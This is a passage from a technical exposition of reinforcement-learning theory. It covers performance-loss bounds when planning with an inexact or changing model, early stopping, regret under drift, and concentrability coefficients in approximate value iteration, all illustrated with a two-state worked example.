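A policy whose value is badly predicted may still be the best one available, so an evaluation error is not yet a performance loss. To connect them, let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy in $M$ and $\pi$ the policy that the planner returns. Adding and subtracting the values in the model gives

$$V^* - V^\pi = \left(V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi}\right) + \left(\hat V^{\pi} - V^{\pi}\right).$$

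The first and last brackets are evaluation errors, which the simulation lemma bounds. The middle bracket compares two policies inside $\hat M$ and is at most the loss $\pi$ would have if the model were correct, so the truncation bounds for exact models apply to it. If the planner ran to convergence, no policy beats $\pi$ inside the model, so the middle bracket is at most zero. The loss is then at most twice the evaluation bound, which is 9.0 with the old lemma and 6.2 with the tight one.

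The true loss in the example is 0.737, the sum of the three brackets. The first is 0 because the model gives the correct value for the optimal policy, always-safe. The second is $6 - 6.897 = -0.897$, and the third is $6.897 - 5.263 = 1.634$. The bound is larger than the true loss because it allows 3.1 for each evaluation error and ignores the negative term. Knowing only $\varepsilon_T$ does not allow a much tighter bound, because $\varepsilon_T$ does not determine which policies the model overvalues or undervalues.

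Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier found a formula that also gives 6.2. They considered a planner that computes its policy exactly from estimated probabilities, stores it in a lookup table and then uses the table in the real system. With $k = \varepsilon_T/2$ and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the loss is

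$$\frac{2\gamma k}{(1-\gamma)\left(1-\gamma(1-k)\right)},$$

which is algebraically twice the bound of Lobel and Parr when the rewards are right. Their proof works backwards from the end of the horizon and asks how large an adversary could make the error at each stage. To inflate a state's value, the adversary shifts probability $k$ onto the best next state. Only $1-k$ is then left to carry forward the errors from later stages. The factor $1-k$ plays the same part here as the surviving overlap does in the other proof.

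Mastin and Jaillet also showed that the loss can reach the factor of two, using an example without discounting in which the agent makes a single decision, between path A and path B. At each step on path A, the agent has a chance $k$ of reaching a state that pays the maximum reward for the rest of the horizon, but in the model it reaches a worthless state instead. On path B, the agent has the same chance of reaching the worthless state, but in the model it reaches the good one. Extra payments along path A, which shrink at each step, make the two paths equally good in the model, and a tiny bonus for B makes the agent choose it. The model underrates the best policy and overrates the chosen one, both by the full amount. With $k = 0.05$ and 20 rewards at stake, the loss approaches the bound of 14.3 out of a possible 20. Mastin and Jaillet said that such cases are unlikely to arise in practice.

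Doubling the tight evaluation bound can make it vacuous, although the original bound never is. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this happens once $\varepsilon_T$ exceeds 0.22.

### Model error as backup error

A seemingly simpler proof treats a backup in $\hat M$ as a backup in $M$ with an error and applies the earlier bound, which covers backup errors from any source. If the values being backed up range from 0 to $H$, the error is at most $\delta = \gamma(\varepsilon_T/2)H$. In the example, the model's values never exceed 6.897, so $\delta = 0.310$. The bound on the loss is then $180\delta$, or 55.9, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 10. It also assumes that the final greedy step uses the true probabilities. The planner normally has to use the model there too, which raises the constant to 200 and the bound to 62.1.

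This route gives such a loose bound because it ignores the fact that every backup uses the same wrong model. The range $H$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound contains three factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the simulation lemma contains two. The extra factor covers errors that change from one round to the next, as in the chain of states that made the backup-error bound tight. With a fixed model, the values instead converge to the exact value of the chosen policy in $\hat M$.

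This fact repairs the argument. Let $\hat V^*$ be the converged values in the model. One backup of $\hat V^*$ in the true environment changes it by at most $\delta$, whether the backup takes the best action or the chosen policy's action. By the argument behind the stopping tests, $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ are then both within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $\hat V^*$, so the loss is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is again 6.2. This matches the tight bound only because the model's $p$ happens to equal $\varepsilon_T/2$. If $p$ is 0.10 in the model and 0.05 in reality, the model's values reach only 6 and the bound falls to 5.4. When the planner finishes, it can compute this bound from $\hat V^*$ and an estimate of $\varepsilon_T$.

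### Stopping early in a wrong model

The three-part split also covers a planner that stops early, and it suggests how to divide effort between data and computation. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, used this kind of accounting for problems in which the agent sees only noisy observations of the state. Their algorithm treats the last $m$ observations and the actions between them as if they were the state. It acts at random for $T$ steps, uses the observed frequencies as its model, and runs $K$ backups from zero. With rewards between −1 and 1, the loss is, with high probability, at most

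$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4(1-\rho)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The first term accounts for errors from estimating the model and from leaving planning unfinished. The second is the error from forgetting everything older than $m$ observations, and neither more data nor more computation reduces it. The constant $\rho$ is positive only if every hidden state can follow every other and can produce every observation, which is a strong assumption.

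The costs of a smaller $\varepsilon$ are very unequal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, going from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about a hundred times as much data but raises the required number of backups only from 30 to 53. By this accounting, the only reason to stop planning early is to save computing time. The two-state example shows that the actual loss can behave differently:

| True $p$ | Modelled $p$ | Loss, 8 backups | Loss, converged | Bound, 8 backups | Bound, converged |
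|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.897 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.737 | 0.737 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.737 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

The bounds add the span test for the eighth backup to twice the tight evaluation bound.

When the true danger is 0.05 and the modelled danger is 0.10, stopping planning early works better than running it to convergence because the two errors offset each other. The short horizon biases the choice toward the risky action, while the overestimated danger biases it toward the safe one. After eight backups, the short horizon still has the larger effect.

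The additive bound cannot show this because it uses the size of each error and ignores its sign. Here the model undervalues always-risky by 1.634, and always-risky loses 0.737 inside the model. Even adding the exact sizes of the three parts gives 4.0 for stopping early and 1.6 for converging, which still puts the two planners in the wrong order.

Errors can also reinforce each other. Suppose the true $p$ is 0.10. Nine backups in a correct model yield the safe action, and so does planning to convergence in a model with $p = 0.08$. But nine backups in the model with $p = 0.08$ yield the risky action and a loss of 0.737, although neither error alone causes any loss. The table therefore does not show that stopping early helps in general, because the benefit depends on the direction of the model's error, which is unknown during planning. Experiments are needed to determine whether shorter horizons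 help on average.

### Continuous states and unlimited costs

The L1 distance is a poor measure of a model's error in predicting a robot's position. Suppose a robot always moves exactly one metre and its model predicts 1.01 metres. The true and predicted next positions never coincide, so $\varepsilon_T$ is 2, the same as if the prediction were wrong by a kilometre. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the policy-loss bound is then 18, which is vacuous.

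The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to be moved, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. For the robot it is 0.01 metres. To use it in a bound, one needs a limit on how quickly the values change with position. If the values in the model differ by at most $L$ per metre and $W$ is the largest Wasserstein distance, then one backup in the wrong model is off by at most $\gamma L W$. With correct rewards, the argument of the section on backup errors then bounds the loss by

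$$\frac{2\gamma L W}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $L = 5$ this is 0.9 for the robot.

The weak point is $L$, because no useful $L$ exists near a cliff edge, where one centimetre can separate a high value from a very low one. Unstable motion causes a similar problem. Lobel and Parr cite work by Asadi, Misra and Littman on how such errors compound over several steps. If the real system multiplies the distance between two nearby positions by up to 1.2 at each step, an error of 0.01 metres per step can grow to 1.87 metres after 20 steps. If it multiplies distances by at most 0.8, the total never exceeds 0.05 metres. The same Wasserstein distance can therefore lead to much larger errors in a system that magnifies small deviations than in one that corrects them.

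When costs have no upper limit, the largest loss over all states can be infinite. Control engineers, for example, often use the squared distance from a target as the cost. The optimal value and the value of the policy from the wrong model are then both quadratic functions of the state. Their difference, the loss, is generally quadratic too, so it grows without limit far from the target. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the loss in each state by a weight $w(s)$ of at least 1 that grows with the distance, and bounds the largest ratio. This bound allows larger losses farther from the target.

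Dividing by a weight helps only if the policy does not keep driving the system to states with larger weights. Specifically, the expected weight one step after state $s$ must be at most $\kappa w(s)$, with $\gamma\kappa < 1$. A backup for such a policy then multiplies the weighted distance between two value functions by at most $\gamma\kappa$, so the simulation lemma's recursion works again with $\gamma\kappa$ in place of $\gamma$.

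In one example, a controller halves the distance $x$ from the target at each step, while noise with variance 0.1 disturbs the system. With the weight $1 + x^2$, the expected next weight is $1.1 + 0.25x^2$, so $\kappa = 1.1$ and, at $\gamma = 0.9$, the contraction factor $\gamma\kappa$ is 0.99. With the weight $1 + 0.1x^2$, the factor is 0.909, and the multiplier $1/(1-\gamma\kappa)$ falls from 100 to 11. Smaller weights also increase the weighted model error far from the target, so the final bound improves by less than the multiplier does. A controller that doubles the distance at each step fails the condition with either weight.

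Earlier work usually required the condition to hold for every action, which is impossible if a controller can push arbitrarily hard. Bozkurt and colleagues require it only for a few policies, including the optimal policies of the two models. They report that this allows a much wider choice of weights, and that a suitable choice can make the weighted bound tighter than the ordinary one even when costs are limited. An engineer would still have to know that the policy from the wrong model keeps the real system stable, which is often uncertain.

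### How far ahead to plan

A receding-horizon controller plans only $N$ steps ahead in the model before each action, and uses a terminal value function to estimate the value of everything after that. In the terms used so far, the terminal function is the starting guess $V_0$, and each extra planning step is one more backup in $\hat M$.

Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter (2023), in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems*, studied the best choice of $N$ when the system is linear and the cost quadratic. Let $e_V$ be the error in the terminal function and $e_M$ a quantity roughly proportional to the model error. In the simplest version of their result, and up to a constant, the controller's estimate of the optimal values is off by at most

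$$q^{N-1} e_V + e_M\left(1 + q + \cdots + q^{N-2}\right),$$

where $q$ is below 1 if the model is accurate enough. The first term shrinks with $N$, because each step of planning reduces the influence of the terminal function. The second grows towards $e_M/(1-q)$, because each step brings in the model error again. It is the same sum that described backup errors in an exact model.

This expression moves steadily from $e_V$ towards $e_M/(1-q)$ as $N$ increases. If $q = 0.8$ and $e_M = 0.01$, the limit is 0.05. Each further step of planning then improves the bound if the terminal function is off by 0.2, but worsens it if the function is off by only 0.02, because the backups move a good estimate towards the worse one that the model supports. The best horizon is therefore either one step or as long as possible. A more detailed version of the bound can rise and then fall, but its lowest point is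 still at one end. With no terminal function, a common choice in practice, a longer horizon always improves the bound.

Even when the best horizon is as long as possible, Shi and colleagues conclude that one slightly above the controllability index is often enough. This index is the number of steps within which the inputs can steer the system to any state, and the bound improves faster once $N$ exceeds it. When the model comes from data, the best horizon depends on the amount of data. For a controller that keeps learning as it runs, they show that the horizon should grow with the logarithm of time, because a fixed horizon would leave an error that no amount of data removes.

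They bound the extra cost by the square of the total error in the model and the values. In a linear-quadratic problem, the controller's action varies smoothly with the model, and near the optimum a small change in the action barely changes the cost. The two-state example lacks this smoothness, so the loss is zero until the model crosses the switching point at 0.074 and then jumps.

The upper bound is lowest at one end of the range of horizons, but the real cost may not be, so Shi and colleagues checked by simulation. They generated five random systems with ten state variables and two inputs, and perturbed each system and its optimal terminal function in five ways. Most of the resulting 25 controllers did best with $N = 1$ or with a horizon long enough for the cost to level off. A few did best in between, for example at $N = 2$ or $N = 3$, but the gain over a long horizon was small. The model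 errors were larger than the theorem permits, so the pattern extends beyond the conditions of the proof, at least for random systems of this kind.

### A wrong model that only saves time

Every bound so far allows some loss, because the planner has only the wrong model. Sometimes the planner can also consult the true environment, but only slowly, as when engineers have an accurate, slow simulator and a rough, fast one. Rakhsha, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Splitting Value Iteration*, showed how to do most of the computation with the rough model and still converge to the correct value function.

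Each round has two parts. The planner first uses the true probabilities $P$ to correct the rewards for the model's mistakes under the current values $V_{k-1}$:

$$\bar r_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\left[P(s'\mid s,a) - \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right] V_{k-1}(s').$$

It then solves $\hat M$ completely with these corrected rewards, which takes little compute, and uses the solution as $V_k$. If $V_{k-1}$ is $V^*$, the correction cancels the model's error exactly, so a backup of $V^*$ in $\hat M$ with the corrected rewards gives the same result as a backup in $M$ with the original ones. The algorithm therefore leaves $V^*$ unchanged.

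In the example with 0.05 in the model and 0.10 in reality, the first round starts from $V_0 = 0$, so the correction is zero. The planner chooses the risky action and values A at 6.897. In the second round, the correction lowers the reward for the risky action from 1 to 0.690. Always choosing risky is now worth 4.756 in the model, so the planner switches to safe and obtains the exact value, 6. Ordinary value iteration in the true environment needs nine backups to make this switch.

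The proof guarantees that each round multiplies the error in the values by at most

$$\gamma' = \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}.$$

This factor is smaller than $\gamma$, the factor for ordinary value iteration, only if $\varepsilon_T$ is below $1-\gamma$. In the example, $\varepsilon_T$ equals $1-\gamma$, so the theorem guarantees no speed-up, although the method is much faster. The guarantee becomes strong with a more accurate model. At $\varepsilon_T = 0.01$, the factor is 0.09, and the constant that multiplies errors in the computed values falls from about 180 to 0.22.

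A bad model can make the method diverge. Suppose the planner is only evaluating the always-risky policy, the true $p$ is 0.20, and the model leaves out falls. Successive estimates of A are then 10, −8 and 24.4, and each round multiplies the size of the error by 1.8. Plain value iteration in the same model would converge, but to the wrong value of 10. The method does converge when the model is too pessimistic, with a true $p$ of 0 and a modeled $p$ of 0.20.

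Rakhsha and colleagues tested it on a grid of 36 cells with a cliff, using models blurred to different degrees. It reached the optimal policy in fewer rounds than value iteration at every degree of blurring shown, while planning in the blurred model alone produced a suboptimal policy. They also built a version that learns from samples and compared it with Dyna, an older design that learns a model from experience and plans in it. With a blurred model, the new version found the optimal policy sooner than Q-learning, a standard method that uses no model, while Dyna never found it.

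This method reduces how often the planner must consult the true environment, but not necessarily the amount of computation, since each round requires solving the whole rough model. The corrections also have to come from the environment where the policy will act. If that environment changes after planning, the corrections become another source of model error.

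## Proofs about an environment that keeps changing

If the environment changes once after planning, the policy is based on a model that is now wrong, and the earlier bounds apply. If the environment keeps changing, the planner can replan, and the loss depends on how far the optimal values shift between plans and how much computation the planner does after each shift.

### How far the optimal values can move

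Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, bounded the movement separately for each part of an MDP. When only the rewards change, the optimal values move by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in any reward. When only the transition probabilities change, by an L1 distance of $\varepsilon_T$, and rewards are at most 1 in size,

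$$\|V^*_1 - V^*_2\|_\infty \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

An older bound used the largest change in any single probability, multiplied by the number of states. With 1,000 states, moving all the probability from one next state to another counts as 1,000 in the old bound and as 2 in the new one.

In the two-state example, when $p$ rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the optimal value of A falls from 6.897 to 6, a change of 0.897. The bound on this change is 9, which is twice the simulation lemma's 4.5 because it also covers negative rewards.

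This proportionality does not hold for the discount factor. A single state that pays 1 forever is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $\gamma$ by 0.009 adds 0.037 to this value when $\gamma$ starts at 0.5, but 900 when it starts at 0.99. The change in value is proportional again only if $\gamma$ stays below some fixed limit under 1. Changing $\gamma$ can also change which action is best. At $p = 0.05$, the risky action is best for $\gamma = 0.9$, but the safe one is for $\gamma = 0.95$.

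### Changes around a base model

Csáji and Monostori then let the environment keep changing forever. In their (ε, δ)-MDPs, the transition probabilities stay within ε of those of a fixed base MDP in the long run, and the rewards stay within δ. (This δ is unrelated to the backup error.) Larger deviations can occur a finite number of times. They had factories in mind, where tired workers or poor materials change how long tasks take, but models rarely include these factors.

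They analysed asynchronous value iteration, which may update only some of the states at each step, and Q-learning, which learns from observed transitions. Each update moves the old value only part of the way towards the new one, and these steps shrink over time. With probability 1, both algorithms end up within

$$\frac{4B}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B = \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

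of the base MDP's optimal values, where $B$ bounds the distance between the current optimum and the base one.

Suppose the base value of $p$ is 0.05 and the actual value varies between 0.04 and 0.06. Then $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $B = 1.8$ and the guarantee bounds the error only by 72, although no value can exceed 10. For value iteration without noise, a direct argument gives a much smaller bound. Backing up the base optimum with the current probabilities changes it by at most 0.062, so by contraction the error settles at no more than 0.62.

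The theorem is loose partly because it covers any contraction, including some that behave worse than Bellman backups. Csáji and Monostori give two functions on the number line that each multiply the distance between any two points by 0.9, with fixed points at 1 and −1. Each function overshoots its fixed point, so alternating between them drives the estimate outwards until it swings between 19 and −19. A Bellman backup cannot overshoot like this, because raising the old values never lowers the new ones.

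Shrinking step sizes work well when changes average out, but they make estimates adapt very slowly to lasting changes. Suppose the step size is $1/n$ at the $n$-th update, and $p$ rises permanently from 0.05 to 0.10 after 1,000 updates. The theorem still applies, with the new $p$ as the base, but the estimate of A needs about a million updates to halve its distance from the new optimum.

Their grid-world experiment does not test lasting change either. At every step, they redrew the probability that the agent would slip to a random neighbouring cell. As the upper limit on this probability rose from 0 to 1, the average cost rose from −55.5 to 46.0. Randomly changing the costs by up to 100 raised the average only to −6.8. But if each draw is independent and hidden from the agent, the environment is equivalent to a fixed MDP with the average slip probability. The experiment therefore shows the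 effect of more randomness, and the rise in cost need not mean that the policy moved further from optimal, since the best achievable cost rises too.

Their scheduling experiment is closer to the problem of replanning. In a simulated workshop with 20 resources, they introduced events such as breakdowns and new jobs partway through. Continuing from the old values was much more efficient than starting again.

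### Replanning from the old values

A simple bound shows what this warm start can achieve. Suppose that $V^*$ moves by at most $d$ between rounds, and that in each round the planner runs $m$ exact backups in the current model, starting from its old values. If the error was $e$ after the last round, it is at most $e + d$ once the environment has moved. The backups then reduce it to at most $\gamma^m(e+d)$. Repeating this, the error settles at no more than

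$$\frac{\gamma^m d}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

A single state whose reward rises steadily reaches this limit exactly. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy loss is at most 18 times this error, by the bound of Singh and Yee:

| Backups per round | Bound on the error in the values | Bound on the policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9d$ | $162d$ |
| 5 | $1.44d$ | $26d$ |
| 10 | $0.535d$ | $9.6d$ |
| 20 | $0.138d$ | $2.5d$ |

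Keeping the error below $d$ takes 7 backups per round at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of recursion for one backup per round, but measures the error after the environment has changed again, so its limit is $10d$. This is the relevant limit for a policy that always acts one change behind the planner's model.

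In the running example, let $p$ start at 0.05 and rise by 0.001 per round. The optimal value of A then moves by at most 0.043 per round, so the policy-loss bound is 6.9 with one backup per round and 0.41 with ten. The true losses are much smaller. With one backup, the estimate of A is too high because it lags behind the falling optimal value. The planner therefore overestimates the loss from a fall into F and switches to safe at $p = 0.071$ instead of 0.075, which loses at most 0.101. With ten backups, it switches at 0.074 and loses 0.002.

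A policy that is never replanned keeps taking the risky action. Its loss is 0.737 after 50 rounds, when $p$ reaches 0.10, and 2.429 after 150 rounds, when $p$ reaches 0.20. No bound like the tracking bound holds for this policy, because the distance from the old optimum can grow with every round.

A planner gets much of the protection without new backups if it updates the probabilities it uses to choose actions. If it keeps its original values but looks one step ahead with the current $p$, it switches to the safe action at $p = 0.065$ and never loses more than 0.309.

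### Uneven change

The tracking bound depends on the largest movement in any single round. Suppose the optimal values move by 1 in total and the planner runs one backup per round. If the movement is spread evenly over 100 rounds, the error after each backup never exceeds 0.09. If it all happens in one round, the error can be 0.9 after that round's backup. In both cases, the errors after each backup add up to at most 9 over all rounds.

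Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, measure this unevenness directly. They treat the environment as moving along a path and bound how far the optimal values can move using the path's length, changes in the speed of drift, and near-ties between actions. Their planning method searches deeper and runs more simulations when drift is fast or uneven, and it also searches deeper when the best actions are nearly tied.

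Adjusting the number of backups to the speed of drift follows from the tracking bound, since a fixed number wastes computation in rounds with little drift. There is less reason to search more near a tie if the aim is only to reduce the immediate loss. The optimal values change gradually even where the best action switches abruptly, so choosing the wrong action near a tie loses little value. Extra search may still help by preventing the policy from switching back and forth.

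### Known future changes

So far, the loss has compared each policy with the one that would be best if the current environment never changed again. A planner that always follows the best policy for the current environment can still choose badly if it ignores a change it could have predicted.

Suppose $p$ is 0.07 today and will be 0 from tomorrow onwards. If $p$ stayed at 0.07, the risky action would be best. But with $p$ at 0, A will be worth 10 tomorrow, so the risky action is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 0.93 \times 10 = 9.37$ today, while the safe action is worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.6$. The agent should therefore take the safe action today and the risky action from tomorrow onwards.

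Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, develop dynamic programming for this setting. The optimal policy becomes a sequence of rules, one for each time step, and each backup uses the next time step's values:

$$V_t(s) = \max_a\left[r_t(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\right].$$

They also allow the discount factor to vary, and even to exceed 1 at some steps, as long as the total weight on future rewards stays bounded. In their grid world with changing dynamics, ordinary Q-learning failed to learn the optimal policy, while versions with time-dependent values succeeded. This approach requires either a forecast of the changes or repeated experience of the same schedule.

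### Regret against a variation budget

Other work bounds the total loss rather than the loss at every moment. Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that does not know the environment and whose rewards are not discounted. Its regret after $T$ steps is the expected total reward of the best time-dependent policy minus the reward that the learner collected. The variation $V$ is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any mean reward and the largest L1 change in any transition distribution from one step to the next, so many tiny changes can count for less than one large one.

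Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm's regret is, with high probability, at most of order

$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\,D\,S\sqrt{A},$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another by the quickest policy.

The powers of $V$ and $T$ arise because the algorithm periodically discards its old data and learns afresh. If each phase lasts $\theta$ steps, learning adds about $\sqrt{\theta}$ regret per phase, or $T/\sqrt{\theta}$ in total. Outdated data within the phases add about $\theta V$. The two terms balance when $\theta = (T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. No algorithm can improve these powers, even in problems with a single state.

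A planner that is given the current model avoids this loss from learning. Adding up the tracking recursion over all rounds bounds its total error by $\gamma^m/(1-\gamma^m)$ times the sum of the initial error and the total movement of $V^*$. For discounted problems, *Tracking Drift* (2026) bounds this movement by $1/(1-\gamma)$ times a variation budget, which is a weighted sum of the changes in rewards and transition probabilities. The optimal values in that paper include a bonus for random action choices.

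Average regret can hide short periods of severe loss. Over a million steps, an average regret of 0.001 per step is compatible with losing the full reward of 1 on 1,000 steps in a row. With a fixed $V$, halving the bound on average regret takes about eight times as many steps.

The theorem of Ortner and colleagues gives no useful bound for the running example either, because the agent can never leave F, which makes the diameter infinite. If repairs instead return the system to A with probability 0.1 per step, and $p$ rises once from 0.05 to 0.10, then $D = 20$ and $V = 0.10$. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the bound on regret exceeds the largest possible total reward for about the first 15 trillion steps. The bound is useful for showing how regret grows with time and variation.

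*Near-Optimal Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Chen and Luo, 2022) found that changes in transitions and costs need different treatment when an agent repeatedly tries to reach a goal. Chen and Luo measure dynamic regret, which compares each attempt with the best policy for the environment at that time. If the optimal policy's expected cost can be as high as 10, their lower bound gives a change in transition probabilities 100 times the weight of an equal change in costs, whereas the change in optimal values alone would suggest a factor of 10. Their algorithms therefore discard old cost data and old transition data on separate schedules.

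### Noticing the change

All of these guarantees require some limit on the changes, but they differ in what the planner must know. The tracking bound assumes that the planner has the current model at every round. Ortner and colleagues do not assume this, but setting their restart schedule requires knowing the variation, or an upper bound on it, in advance. Chen and Luo also provide an algorithm that works without knowing the amount of change, but its bound is weaker.

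The safe action produces no data on $p$, so engineers who use it on a whole fleet of identical machines could not detect a change in $p$, even if they replanned after every step. To detect one, they have to keep trying the risky action on some machines.

Even then, the estimate takes time to become reliable. If $p$ has settled at 0.10, the estimate from 200 trials still falls below the switching point of 0.074 roughly one time in ten, and the trials destroy about 20 machines. If $p$ rose by 0.001 with every trial, it would rise by 0.2 before the engineers finished collecting the data. When trials do too much damage or the environment changes too fast, the planner has to guard in advance against a set of possible changes.

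## Proofs about errors that are small on average but large where the policy goes

The bound for inexact backups depends on $\delta$, the largest error in any state. A planner that fits a function to its backups rarely controls $\delta$. It computes the backup at a sample of states and chooses the function with the smallest average squared error there. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, pointed out that most common fitting methods, from least squares to neural networks, minimise an average error of this kind and can still leave a large error in some states.

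Suppose the fit has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 over the data. If it is exact everywhere except in one state that makes up 1% of the data, it is off by 1.0 in that state, because $\sqrt{0.01 \times 1^2} = 0.1$. Under a policy that spends half its time in that state, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1^2} \approx 0.71$. The policy visits the state 50 times as often as it appears in the data, so the error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{50}$.

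The largest such ratio over all states is a concentrability coefficient. If it is $C$, the average squared error where the policy goes is at most $C$ times the average over the data, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most $\sqrt{C}$.

The greedy step easily produces policies with large ratios because it favours states that the fit overvalues, as it did with the invented value for F.

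### How visits enter the bound

Let $\mu(s)$ be the share of the data from state $s$, and measure the average size of an error $f$ by

$$\|f\|_{p,\mu} = \Big(\sum_s \mu(s)\,|f(s)|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the mean absolute error, and with $p = 2$ it is the root-mean-square error. Let $\bar\delta$ be a limit on this average for every backup, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of starting states. Munos proved that after many backups the greedy policy $\pi$ satisfies, in the limit,

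$$\|V^* - V^\pi\|_{p,\rho} \le \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; C^{1/p}\; \bar\delta.$$

This bound has the same form as the older bound for largest errors, except for the factor $C^{1/p}$. As $p$ grows, that factor tends to 1 and the bound approaches the older one.

The coefficient comes from tracking how one error spreads through later backups. Suppose a backup is wrong in state $s'$. The next backup averages over next states, so it passes the error to each state in proportion to the probability of moving from there to $s'$. After several more backups, the error affects a state in proportion to the probability of reaching $s'$ in that many steps. Each backup has its own greedy policy, so this probability comes from a product of different transition matrices, $P_{\pi_1}P_{\pi_2}\cdots$, one for each step. Overestimates spread this way, but underestimates spread according to the optimal policy's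 transitions.

Acting adds more steps. The final policy may run for some time before it reaches a state where the inherited error matters, which puts further copies of its own transition matrix at the front of the product. The policies are unknown before planning, so Munos replaced them with the worst possible sequence:

$$c(m) = \max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_m,\,s} \frac{(\rho P_{\pi_1}\cdots P_{\pi_m})(s)}{\mu(s)}, \qquad C = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{m\ge 1} m\,\gamma^{m-1} c(m).$$

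The numerator of $c(m)$ is the probability of being in $s$ after $m$ steps. The factor $m$ appears in $C$ because there are $m$ ways to divide $m$ steps between acting and planning. The weights add up to 1, so $C$ is an average of the ratios $c(m)$.

In the two-state example with $p = 0.10$, suppose the system starts in A and F makes up 1% of the data. The risky action brings the system to F with probability 0.10 after one step and 0.65 after ten, so $c(1) = 10$ and $c(10) = 65$. The average is $C = 75$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is then about $1{,}560\,\bar\delta$ for root-mean-square errors, compared with $180\,\delta$ for largest errors.

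If every backup is exact in A but 0.156 too high in F, the root-mean-square error over the data is only 0.0156. But the value of F settles at 1.56, just high enough for the greedy policy to take the risky action and lose 0.737. If half the data came from F, the same average error would allow an error of at most 0.022 there, far too little to change the choice. The bound is 24 for the first data set, which is vacuous, and 4.0 for the second, where $C = 2$.

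### When the values converge

Munos observed that fitted values sometimes converge in practice. When they do, the bound is tighter, as was the bound based on the largest error. It replaces $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ with $2/(1-\gamma)$ and uses a coefficient with ordinary discounting, $(1-\gamma)\sum_m \gamma^m c(m)$. With 1% of the data from F, this gives 2.15 instead of 24.

An earlier line of the same proof, before any averaging over data, gives an even tighter bound. It multiplies the error in each state by the combined discounted number of visits to that state under the optimal and chosen policies. The optimal policy never enters F, and the risky policy makes 4.74 discounted visits to F, so the bound is $4.74 \times 0.156 = 0.739$. The true loss is 0.737. Almost all the slack in the bound of 2.15 therefore comes from replacing actual visits with worst-case ratios.

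That line also shows which data are best to collect. The coefficient is 1 if half the data follow the discounted visits of the chosen policy and half those of the optimal one. In the example, 24% of the data would then come from F. Munos noted that running the current policy supplies the first half, but nobody can sample the second because the optimal policy is unknown. He suggested using a fairly uniform distribution or a randomised policy instead.

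### Long corridors and the number of states

A coefficient that is easier to calculate compares the data with single transitions, using the largest value of $P(s' \mid s,a)/\mu(s')$. But with uniform data, one deterministic transition is enough to raise it to its maximum, the number of states.

Munos used a corridor of $N$ states to show the difference. Either end gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the agent can never leave it. Elsewhere the agent tries to move left or right and succeeds with probability 0.9. If the agent starts in a random state and always tries to move left, the probability of being at the left end grows by at most $0.9/N$ per step. The ratio $c(m)$ is therefore at most $1 + 0.9m$ however long the corridor is. At $\gamma = 0.9$, $C$ is at most 18.1, while the single-transition coefficient for 1,000 states is 1,000.

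The planner in this example fits a straight line to the values. Minimising the largest error gives a flat line that is off by 0.5 at every state. The corresponding bound is 90, although no value exceeds 10. Minimising the mean absolute error gives a line at zero, which is off by 1 at the two end states and exact at the others. With 1,000 states, the mean error is 0.002 and the bound on the average loss is 6.5.

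Every policy is greedy with respect to a flat value function. Even if the agent breaks ties in the worst way and never reaches an end, the average loss over starting states is only about 0.16, because most starting states are too far from either end for the reward there to matter.

Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos (2010) tightened the general analysis in another way, by showing that the loss depends on the average of a squared ratio of distributions rather than on its largest value. Suppose a state makes up one millionth of the data and a policy spends one ten-thousandth of its time there. The largest ratio is then at least 100, but this state adds only $10^{-6} \times 100^2 = 0.01$ to the average square. They also found that errors in later backups contribute more to the loss, as they do in the bound for largest errors.

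### Which policies the data must cover

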